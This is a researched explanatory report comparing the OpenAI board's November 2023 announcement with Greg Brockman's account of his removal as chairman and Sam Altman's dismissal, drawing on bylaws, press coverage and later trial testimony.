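# Greg Brockman's account of his removal from OpenAI's board in November 2023, and the board's account

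## Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023, and what posts did Brockman hold?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the organisation behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed its chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board, but announced that he would stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours. In a post on the social network X that night, written on behalf of himself and Altman, he gave a timeline of the day's calls. The two accounts differ on how the decision came about. The board wrote that it followed a deliberative review, while Brockman wrote that the news had surprised him and Altman.

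### The nonprofit and the company under it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk among its founders. By 2019 its leaders saw that the research would need very large sums. Confino (2023) recounted in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on the profits.

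The nonprofit, whose legal name was OpenAI, Inc., stayed in charge. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) describes it as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its directors dismissed Altman, and in the announcement published that day (OpenAI, 2023) they called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Several companies lay between the nonprofit and the operating business. *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) calls this arrangement "a web of control and money".

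Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but did not control it. It had no seat on the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly heard of Altman's dismissal one minute before the public did. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, neither Microsoft nor the venture capital firms that had invested could vote out directors. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". Microsoft's leverage came chiefly from the computing power that it supplied and could in principle withhold.

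The April 2023 company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a company linked to OpenAI's profit-making arm, opens by warning investors that the duty to the nonprofit's mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company might never make one. *The Economist* noted in *Non-profit motives* in November 2023 that the board would also decide whether and when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before that point.

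Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018 and voted to dismiss Altman, said in a video deposition that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported, but the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. The jury saw the deposition in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. A part-time board with full legal control and little independent knowledge of the business depends heavily on what the chief executive tells it, which helps to explain why the directors framed their complaint against Altman as one about candour.

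### The six directors

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, three were senior executives of OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who was chief scientist. The other three worked outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute. The BBC remarked that the board was unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

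The board called D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner its independent directors, and OpenAI said in the announcement that the independent directors held no equity and made up a majority of the board. They held three of the four seats left after the removals, but before then they had held three of six, which was not a majority.

Some people disputed that these directors were independent. The day after the dismissal, Loeber argued in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, because Quora's chat product, Poe, partly competed with OpenAI while also using its models. Loeber also objected that McCauley and Toner both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and so were likely to vote alike. Neither point contradicts the board's claim, which was only about employment and equity.

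### Chairman and president

Brockman held two posts with similar-sounding titles, and they belonged to different parts of the organisation.

Brockman chaired the nonprofit's board, which supervised Altman, the chief executive. He was also OpenAI's president, which made him one of Altman's executives. In *OpenAI leadership team update*, Altman (2022) announced the post of president in May 2022 as "a new role" that combined coding with work on company strategy, and added that Brockman was then busy training OpenAI's main AI systems.

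The board removed Brockman as chairman, but he was to remain at the company as president (Fortune, 2023). He would report to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive (Giles, 2023). He also lost his seat as a director. The board's announcement did not state this directly, but it listed OpenAI's four directors as Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

A few hours later, Brockman resigned as president and left OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen, writing in a Harvard law journal, report that the board had dismissed him as its chairman but the company had retained him. The often repeated version in which he resigned as chairman in protest therefore gets the order wrong. The distinction matters for judging the board's conduct because four directors had decided both that Brockman should no longer help oversee OpenAI and that he should go on working there. They needed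 a reason for each decision, and a reason for dismissing Altman would not justify either.

### How directors could be removed

*Non-profit motives* reports that a majority of directors could add or remove board members. Other press reports added that the majority needed neither advance warning nor a formal meeting. The bylaws behind these reports, dated 4 January 2016, are public because OpenAI had to file them with California's attorney general. They are part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

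A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can have "members" with similar voting rights. Article II of the bylaws makes the serving directors the members, so the people who run the organisation also have the exclusive right to elect and remove its directors. Under Article IV, the members can remove a director at any time, "with or without cause".

The two capacities come with different procedures:

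- **Members** can act without a meeting and without prior notice if enough of them sign a written consent. "Enough" means the number of votes that would carry the decision at a meeting where every member was present and voting. With six members, that is four.
- **Directors** can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing. Otherwise they need a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post.

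Under this text, four members could remove Altman and Brockman from the board without telling either of them beforehand. Dismissing a chief executive is ordinary board business, which formally required either a meeting with notice or unanimous consent. If the four removed Altman and Brockman from the board first, they would be the only directors left, and anything they all signed would be unanimous.

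It is uncertain whether the four directors proceeded in this way. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reported from trial evidence that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all signed a document on 16 November, the day before the announcement. The document ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Field's article does not mention the board seats, so it is unclear whether the document also dealt with them.

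There are other reasons for caution about the 2016 bylaws. They cap the board at seven directors, but OpenAI's tax filing for 2019 lists eight, so the members had either amended the bylaws by then or ignored them. The removal rule could have changed too, although the reports of November 2023 describe it in the same terms. The certificate of incorporation filed with the bylaws, dated December 2015, also provides that the corporation "shall not have any members", yet the bylaws gave members the power of removal a month later.

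The 2016 bylaws contain no office of chairman, and they let any two directors call a special meeting. This explains how the board could meet without its chairman's knowledge, which Confino found odd because chairmen usually decide when and where a board meets. The bylaws provide for a president, a secretary and a treasurer. The president they describe is the nonprofit's chief executive, who presides at board meetings, which is a different job from the one Brockman took up in 2022. On this text, Brockman's chairmanship gave him no means of stopping a special meeting, though as a director he was entitled to the 48 hours' notice.

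The voting threshold for dismissing the chief executive has since risen. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, compared the old and new rules as a paid expert witness for Musk at the trial. He found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had once been enough, but that since October 2025 the decision has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

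### From nine directors to six

The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023, as three members left and nobody replaced them. Loeber, who reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles, dates the departures to January, March and July. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, left in March without a public explanation. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president.

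| 2023 | Who left | Directors remaining | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | – | 9 | 5 |
| January | Reid Hoffman | 8 | 5 |
| 23 March | Shivon Zilis | 7 | 4 |
| 13 July | Will Hurd | 6 | 4 |

The four directors who acted in November were a majority of the six-member board. On a board of nine that included Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, they would have been one vote short. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote with them, so the four would have had to confide in one of the other three and win that person over.

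Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed, but on vote counts alone that is too strong. One more director could not have outvoted the four, because four votes are a majority on a board of seven. The number of votes needed fell from five to four when Zilis left in March, reducing the board from eight to seven, and did not change when Hurd left in July. A seventh director might still have talked one of the four out of it or warned Altman.

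Because the board was small, the independent directors also needed Sutskever. They had three of the six votes, one short of a majority. Under the 2016 bylaws, three votes could have carried a meeting that only four directors attended, but all six would have received two days' notice. To act in secret, the independent directors needed a fourth signature, which had to come from one of the OpenAI executives on the board.

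The essayist Gwern offered one explanation for why the seats stayed empty, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced that week. Altman had wanted Toner off the board that autumn over a paper she had co-written. Without her, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats, and by voting together they could have filled the vacancies with people who agreed with Altman. In Gwern's view, the directors had been unable to settle on new colleagues because everyone understood this. The argument is plausible, but it depends on Sutskever voting with Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had at one point supported Toner's removal, though by then he had also been thinking for a long time about removing Altman.

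That testimony comes from a deposition in *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's lawyer read out a sentence from a newspaper article saying that Sutskever had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement, and Sutskever confirmed it. Asked which dynamics he meant, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and that the moment came after a series of rapid departures. He could not remember who had left, but the three departures of 2023 fit the description. He objected to the word "planning" because he had not thought removing Altman was feasible until the board shrank. At the trial the following May, he again said he had weighed his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

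## What did the board and Brockman each say on 17 November, and where do they conflict?

### The day in order

Nearly all the clock times for that Friday come from Brockman's account, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* reproduces in full. Brockman does not give a time zone, but Pacific is by far the most likely, since OpenAI has its offices in San Francisco and Altman had taken part in a summit there the day before.

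On the night of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday. When Altman joined the Google Meet call at that time, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told Altman that he was being fired and that the news would go out very soon.

At 12:19 pm Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent a link. On this second call Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat and that Altman had been fired. Brockman testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the call lasted eight minutes and that nobody gave him a reason, according to Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial for The Verge. If he joined as soon as the link arrived, the call ended at about 12:31. Brockman wrote that OpenAI published the board's announcement "around the same time".

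Brockman resigned that afternoon in a message to OpenAI's staff, which he also posted on X. He said he was proud of what they had built since starting in his apartment eight years earlier, then wrote, "But based on today's news, I quit" (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). He wished his colleagues well and said he still believed in the mission of creating safe AGI. Giles's story went online at 8:22 pm Eastern time (5:22 pm in San Francisco), so Brockman had quit within little more than five hours of Sutskever's text.

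Fortune (2023) described the resignation as "apparently in solidarity with Altman", but this was the magazine's inference. Brockman's resignation message, as Giles quotes it, mentions neither Altman nor the board seat, and "today's news" could refer to both.

Brockman wrote his timeline of the calls after leaving OpenAI and posted it on Friday night. He closed by promising "greater things coming soon".

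### The board's announcement

Most of the announcement concerns Murati's qualifications, OpenAI's mission and its history. Two sentences give the case against Altman, and one deals with Brockman.

The directors first said that Altman's departure followed a "deliberative review process by the board". They did not say when the review began, who carried it out, whether lawyers took part or whether Altman had a chance to respond. The phrase "by the board" also overstates who was involved, since two of the six members, Altman and the chairman, Brockman, learned the result by video call. Sutskever later testified that he held the discussions only with the independent directors, and that he kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make them disappear.

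The board said its review had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. This charge is narrower than many readers assumed, because it concerns what Altman told the directors. It does not include any claim that he deceived staff, investors or the public, or that he committed a crime or financial misconduct. "Not consistently" also implies that he was candid some of the time.

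In the second sentence, the board said it no longer had confidence in Altman's ability to lead OpenAI. This is a judgement, and nobody could refute it as they might refute the finding about candour. In a further statement within the announcement, the directors thanked Altman for helping to found and build OpenAI, and said that new leadership was necessary.

OpenAI gave no example of a lack of candour in the text, and the company declined to answer when reporters asked for one, according to O'Brien (2023) in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. On Sunday 19 November, the board said in another statement that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The passages Field quotes repeat the charge in different words, again without an example.

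Toner's testimony at the trial partly explains the gap. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in The Verge's live coverage, she said that the dismissal resulted from a "pattern of behavior" that included problems of honesty and candour, and that no one action had caused it. The directors therefore had no single incident to announce, but they could have described one or two examples. Because they did not, outsiders had to guess. Field recalls a "laundry list of conspiracy theories" on X. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, guessed more soberly that the trouble lay with Altman himself and not with OpenAI's technology or business.

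The board announced that, "as a part of this transition", Brockman "will be stepping down as chairman of the board" and will stay in his role at the company, reporting to the chief executive. The directors gave no reason for the change. They did not accuse him of anything, and named only Altman in their finding on candour.

The list of directors in the paragraph before that sentence omits Brockman, so he was no longer on the board. Someone who read the sentence alone, though, would probably conclude that he had agreed to give up the chair and remain an ordinary director. The directors were no blunter about Altman, who "will depart" as chief executive and "leave the board", and the words "fired", "dismissed" and "removed" do not appear in the announcement. "Stepping down" misdescribed Brockman's position, but it seems to be part of this general politeness rather than a special attempt to disguise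 what had happened to him.

### Brockman's account

Brockman published the post from his own account but wrote it on behalf of himself and Altman. It begins "Sam and I" and refers to both men by their first names. Altman reposted it, and TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Ex-CEO and President Say They’re ‘Shocked and Saddened’* treated it as a joint statement.

The joint authorship affects how far readers can rely on each part of the account. Brockman was not on the noon call, so the description of it must have come from Altman. Brockman had first-hand knowledge only of the 12:23 call and the two messages before it. He qualified the statement about when OpenAI's other managers found out with "as far as we know".

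Brockman wrote that he was told on the call that he would lose his board seat but keep his job, and that he was "vital to the company". The announcement contains no similar praise of him. Brockman does not mention anyone asking whether he wanted to stay on these terms.

He wrote that the management team learned of the decision shortly after he did, except for Murati, who had found out the night before. He did not criticise her for it. Murati had played a much larger part than his account suggests. According to Field, she had given Sutskever screenshots and records of text messages, and he took his concerns to the board in a 52-page memo about Altman. Toner testified that conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the decision, and that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team so. Brockman did not hint at any of this in his post, and he may well not have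 known it on the Friday night.

The account does not address the charge about candour or offer another explanation. The board's announcement had been public for hours by then, so Altman and Brockman knew what it alleged, but they wrote only that they were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened".

That remark could mean either that the directors had given Altman no reason at noon or that they had given one that made no sense to him. The account records only that Sutskever told Altman he was being fired and that the news would be out soon. It doesn't mention Altman asking for a reason or Sutskever refusing to give one. Brockman testified two and a half years later that he himself received no explanation, but that testimony concerns only his own call.

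Altman did not address the board's charge in his posts that day either. He wrote that he had loved his time at OpenAI and would say more later about what was next. He compared the day to reading his own eulogy while still alive, and later joked that if he started "going off", the board should pursue him for the full value of his shares. Readers can infer little from his silence on the charge, because people who have just lost a job often avoid arguing about the reasons in public, and a general denial of a charge with no particulars would have been hard to make convincing.

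The post is milder in tone than some of the coverage implied. In it, Altman and Brockman said they were "shocked and saddened", thanked their supporters and told people not to worry about them. It contains no challenge to the directors' right to act and no accusation that the board was "going rogue", which the headline of O'Brien's article attributed to Brockman.

In private they may have used harsher language. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of the two men calling employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of the exact words. Brockman testified in 2026 that the board's actions had felt wrong to him: "Wrongly conceived, wrongly executed."

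### Comparing the two

| Subject | The board's announcement | Brockman's account |
|---|---|---|
| How the decision came about | A "deliberative review process" | Does not mention a review; the two men learned of the decision on Friday's calls |
| Why Altman was dismissed | Not consistently candid with the board | Gives no reason and does not respond to the charge |
| Brockman's place on the board | "Stepping down as chairman"; missing from the list of directors | Removed from the board |
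| Brockman's job | Will remain, reporting to the chief executive | Heard that he would keep it; had resigned before posting |
| Murati | Interim chief executive, effective immediately | Found out on Thursday night |
| Other managers | Not mentioned | Found out shortly after Brockman |

The two accounts directly contradict each other only in the third row, where Brockman was right. The board said he was "stepping down", which implies that he chose to leave, but his colleagues had already decided to remove him when they told him. The board also mentioned only his role as chair, although he had lost his board seat as well.

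The directors' list supports him on the second point, and OpenAI's later wording supports him on both. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. In its 2024 summary of that review, OpenAI described the subject as the "removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman" from the board. More than 750 employees had also used the verb "remove" in their letter of protest to the directors a few days after the event. Their letter is weaker evidence, because most of them probably knew about the removal only from the news and from Brockman's post.

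The board's statement and Brockman's account agree that the directors wanted him to keep his job. But the directors told him this at about the same time as they told the public, so they had written that he "will remain" before they could have heard his answer. He had quit by the end of the afternoon.

The two statements in the first row need not conflict. Directors can deliberate about a chief executive for weeks and still shock him with their decision if they keep the discussions secret. Brockman's surprise shows that the directors kept their secret, but not how carefully they had thought.

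Two people who had helped bring about the dismissal gave better evidence against the word "deliberative". Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that the process was "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience in board matters. Robertson and colleagues reported that Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about firing Altman. Both had reason to distance themselves from the decision, since within days Murati wanted Altman back and Sutskever signed the employees' petition for his return. But Sutskever's remark carries some weight because he was criticising a process in which he had played a leading part.

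The directors wrote that they expected a "seamless transition" under Murati, which is also in tension with Brockman's account. If he was right about the management team, the executives responsible for carrying out the transition learned of the change at about the same time as the public, or later. The directors had put secrecy first, so they could not also prepare the company.

### The document signed on 16 November

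The strongest evidence for checking Brockman's timeline is the document dismissing Altman and appointing Murati, which the four directors signed on 16 November. Brockman's account does not mention the document or suggest that he knew it existed.

The document is consistent with Brockman's claim that Murati heard the news on Thursday night, since the directors had chosen her as interim CEO by Thursday. It does not prove that she heard then, because they could have chosen her before telling her.

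The four had already signed, so Sutskever was using the noon call to deliver a decision to Altman, not to open a discussion. Altman could have tried to change their minds, but nothing in Brockman's account suggests that they invited him to. The 2016 bylaws required 48 hours' notice of a board meeting, and a text on Thursday night about a call at noon on Friday gave far less. But a call that only announced a decision would not have needed notice, provided that the four had validly made the decision beforehand.

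Field's description of the document does not mention Brockman, so it gives no date for the decision to remove him.

OpenAI published the announcement at about the time of Brockman's call, and the text already included his removal as chairman and a list of four directors. The four must have decided to remove him before they released it, and very probably before Sutskever texted him at 12:19. It is unknown whether they had decided by Thursday, when they signed the order dismissing Altman, or added Brockman's removal on Friday morning.

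## Why did the board remove Brockman but ask him to stay, and what came of it?

Toner and McCauley have both testified about why they voted to dismiss Altman. In the press coverage of their testimony, neither gives a reason for removing Brockman, and D'Angelo does not appear to have given one in public. McCauley came closest when she said that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. She does not name those people in Piedmont Exedra's report, so it would be a guess to say they included Brockman.

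The best evidence of a reason is a memo that Sutskever wrote about Brockman before the removals.

### The Brockman memo

In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo critical of Brockman, similar to the Altman memo, and sent it to the board. He had just testified that he had sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors. He probably sent the Brockman memo to the same three, but Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, did not ask. When Molo asked whether a copy still existed, Sutskever said that "various lawyers" had one, including his own. His lawyer told him not to answer further questions about who else might have it.

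Musk's side then asked the court for the memo, and in mid-October Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce it. According to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), Hixson considered the memo relevant and did not blame Musk's lawyers for asking late. They had known only that it was "self-deleting", so they had no reason to think a copy survived. The MLex summary mistakenly calls it a memo "by" Brockman, but Sutskever testified that he wrote it himself.

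Sutskever resisted the order. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reports that he argued the memo was confidential and outside the agreed scope of discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. His lawyers offered to let the other side review it under strict confidentiality. Musk's lawyers asked Hixson to start contempt proceedings, but he declined because his order had set no firm deadline. He then gave Sutskever until 5 November to comply, unless the district court put the order on hold.

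The district judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, instead upheld the order on 31 October. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) quotes her describing the memo as one the board "reviewed before firing Sam Altman in November 2023". She was ruling on whether Sutskever had to hand over a document, not on why the directors had acted. Still, her description agrees with his testimony, and together they make it fairly safe to say that at least some of the four directors had a written complaint about Brockman before they removed him. Neither source shows that the directors believed the complaint or acted on it.

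The memo's text does not appear to have become public, though Sutskever had a deadline to give it to Musk's lawyers. In January 2026, lawyers in a separate copyright case against OpenAI were still asking for a copy. They wanted it quickly because it "addressed concerns" about Brockman, whom they were due to question on 29 January, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang gives OpenAI until midnight tonight to object* (2026). The memo also does not seem to be among the exhibits from the first days of the Musk trial described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), but the trial ran for more than two weeks after those exhibits came out.

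Some journalists may have read Sutskever's memo about Brockman. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever had compiled roughly 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman. The memos drew on Slack messages and human resources documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). If the 70 pages consist only of the 52-page Altman memo and the Brockman memo, the Brockman memo is about 18 pages long.

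### The complaints about Brockman

The details of the complaints are known mainly from press reports. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in the 2025 book *The Optimist* that Sutskever gave the board a document about alleged bullying by Brockman. Hagey also reported that Murati had said Brockman's relationship with Altman made her job impossible, and that many employees had already asked Altman to rein Brockman in.

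Hagey's article in the Journal that spring gave more detail about Murati's complaint. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. The summary is secondhand, and thezvi thinks Altman deserved to be dismissed, but it fits what Hagey says in the book.

It also describes an awkward reporting line. Murati could hardly discipline Brockman, her subordinate, when he was a close ally of her boss, Altman, and chaired the board above them both. The directors' plan would have solved this by making Murati chief executive in Altman's place and removing Brockman from the board. Brockman would then have had nobody to appeal to over her head and would no longer have been her supervisor. This would explain why the directors wanted to take away his board seat but keep him in his job. But it is an inference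 from the plan, and none of the four directors is known to have described it in these terms.

A document from the trial gives the complaint some indirect support. In September 2022, Murati wrote a list of criticisms of Altman's management, which she apparently shared with him. Field reports that she asked him to bring his concerns directly to her and wrote that he undermined the company's leadership when he did not. She stood by these criticisms in her deposition. The passages Field quotes do not mention Brockman, so they show only that Murati was already complaining about people bypassing her a year before the removals.

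The allegation of bullying is harder to reconcile with the board's plan to keep Brockman as president. Directors who took it seriously would have had good reason to hesitate before announcing that plan, and Brockman says they told him he was vital to the company. Perhaps they thought the allegation was exaggerated, or believed Murati could control him once she was in charge.

In the Altman memo, Sutskever also wrote that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from Stripe, the payments company where he was chief technology officer before OpenAI. The claim appears in a passage alleging that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever where the Stripe claim came from. He said that Murati had told him and that he had "fully believed" her. He had not checked it with Brockman because, he said, it had not occurred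 to him.

The testimony is good evidence that Sutskever made the claim, but almost no evidence that the claim is true. Brockman left Stripe in May 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December, which is consistent with either being dismissed or choosing to leave. Even if the claim were true, how he left another company eight years earlier would be a weak reason to remove him from the board. The claim matters more as a sign of how Sutskever worked. If he used the same method in the Brockman memo, some of its complaints may also have come from one person and gone unchecked.

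### Votes, signatures and secrecy

The directors may also have had a procedural reason to remove Brockman. If he had still been a director on 16 November, when the four signed the document dismissing Altman, the 2016 bylaws would have required them to either get his signature as well or give him notice of a meeting and hold it. The four could avoid both by first using their power as members to remove him and Altman from the board.

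This explanation requires no complaint about Brockman's work, so it easily accounts for the offer to keep him. It would also mean he had lost his seat by Thursday, a day before Sutskever told him. But it depends entirely on bylaws that may have been out of date by 2023. The evidence for the complaints is stronger, because Sutskever said under oath that he sent the board written criticism of Brockman. The directors could have had both reasons.

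The motive may also have been more personal. Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had supported removing Toner from the board. He had also wanted D'Angelo to leave, or at least to stay out of some decisions, after Quora launched its competing chatbot in February 2023, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. Brockman had therefore wanted to end or limit the board roles of two of the four people who removed him, though WIRED's article does not say whether they knew this at the time. Once Altman had gone, Brockman could not have outvoted the other four, but as chairman he would have taken part in their later discussions.

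The evidence explains why the discussions were kept secret from Altman better than it explains why they were kept from Brockman. Sutskever said he feared that Altman would make the discussions "disappear", a reason that concerned only Altman. He also sent the Altman memo by a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. When Molo asked why the memo had not gone to the entire board, Sutskever answered that he was talking only with the independent directors. That excluded Brockman, but the answer doesn't explain why.

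The likely explanation is that the four expected anything they told Brockman to reach Altman. Brockman worked closely with Altman, and he had his own reasons to object because he was the subject of a critical memo. He resigned within hours and published a joint account with Altman that night, which is consistent with this explanation. But this is inference too, and Sutskever's stated fear about Altman is not testimony about Brockman.

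### Resignations and the Microsoft offer

The plan to keep Brockman failed the same day, when he resigned. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other senior researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, followed him. Pachocki's departure was especially awkward for Sutskever. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, Altman had promised both men that they could direct OpenAI's research, and the resulting conflict led Sutskever to start looking for a way to replace Altman.

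On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate their return. Murati now wanted to rehire them both, but the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and that the three researchers would join them. Meyer (2023) had already written by that morning, in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, that the two founders "now work for Microsoft". Nadella also offered to hire all of OpenAI's other employees. This made a mass resignation a realistic threat, because staff could leave without losing their colleagues or access to large amounts of computing power.

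### The staff letter

In a letter to the board on the same Monday, employees threatened to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 staff, or roughly 97 per cent, soon signed it, and Field puts the eventual number at more than 750.

The letter says that the process by which the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". It also criticizes the board for replacing Murati as interim chief executive within two days.

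The staff were objecting to how the directors had acted, and the passages Field quotes do not defend Brockman's conduct or answer any complaint about him. Most of the signatories had presumably never heard of the Brockman memo, but its author signed, and so did Murati, whose name came first. Both had reportedly given the board complaints about Brockman before they protested against the way it removed him.

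They may not have changed their minds about him, because by then the argument was about whether OpenAI would survive. Sutskever testified that the company's executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He remembered Toner answering that this could be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed. Sutskever did not mention a similar warning about Brockman, so the letter is poor evidence that staff would have revolted over Brockman's removal alone.

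### Brockman's return, and what he has said since

The board agreed to reinstate Altman on the night of 21 November, and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. As part of the compromise, neither Altman nor Brockman got his seat back. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, but Brockman was not among the directors who joined with him.

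Brockman therefore ended the week in much the position the four directors had planned for him. He was president of the company but no longer chaired the board or had a vote on it. However, he worked under Altman again instead of under Murati, who went back to being chief technology officer. If the directors had meant to stop him from going around her, the settlement undid that part of their plan. He is still OpenAI's president, and in 2026 he also took on responsibility for its products.

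Brockman has said little publicly about why he lost his seat. At the trial he said that nobody had given him a reason on the call and that the board's actions had been wrong. WIRED reports that he did not specify why he had supported Toner's removal. The court had unsealed parts of his 2025 deposition before the trial, and in May 2026 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the transcript to the copyright plaintiffs, according to MLex (2026). That order concerned the transcript's relevance to OpenAI's commercial plans, not to the events of November 2023. Brockman does not appear to have responded publicly to the reported complaints that he bullied colleagues and bypassed Murati.

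## What has later evidence shown about the charge that Altman was not candid?

The board said on 17 November that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and that it had reached this view through a deliberative review. The two claims need separate tests, because how carefully directors review a matter does not determine whether their conclusion is correct.

Much of the testimony that later made headlines was about what Altman told colleagues, not directors. It may point to a habit of not being candid, but it does not prove that he behaved that way with the board.

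### Toner's examples

On Sunday 19 November, the board again complained that Altman had not been transparent with the directors, and called his dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Field reports that Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement.

The directors gave few details for the next six months. In December Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust but would not discuss specifics, as Robison (2023) recounted in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. People familiar with the board's thinking told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the directors said little partly because they worried that an apology over one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for firing Altman. The incident was apparently his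 lobbying for a director's removal.

Toner finally gave examples in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board", according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said he had an innocuous-sounding explanation each time, but eventually the four directors could no longer believe him.

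Her best-supported example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter. She repeated under oath that she had seen screenshots there, according to Robertson and colleagues. A Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different account, in which she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both accounts, nobody had told her beforehand.

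Zilis, who was also a director then, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. She is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but she had first-hand knowledge. She must have used "entire" loosely, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew about the company's product. Altman had not informed the outside directors, whose job was to supervise him.

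Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, two members of the new board, replied to Toner in The Economist that month. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reason to think the omission was minor, but not that it didn't happen. The blogger thezvi, who generally sides with the old board, agreed in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* that it was not very serious on its own, because nobody expected ChatGPT to attract so much attention.

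Toner's second example was the OpenAI startup fund, which invests in other AI companies. Altman owned the fund, and Toner said he had not told the board. If she is right, he again withheld something the directors needed to know, because a chief executive's outside interests can conflict with his duties. OpenAI ended his ownership in 2024. The passages of Taylor and Summers's reply that thezvi reproduces do not mention the fund.

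She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, a complaint that her later testimony made more specific.

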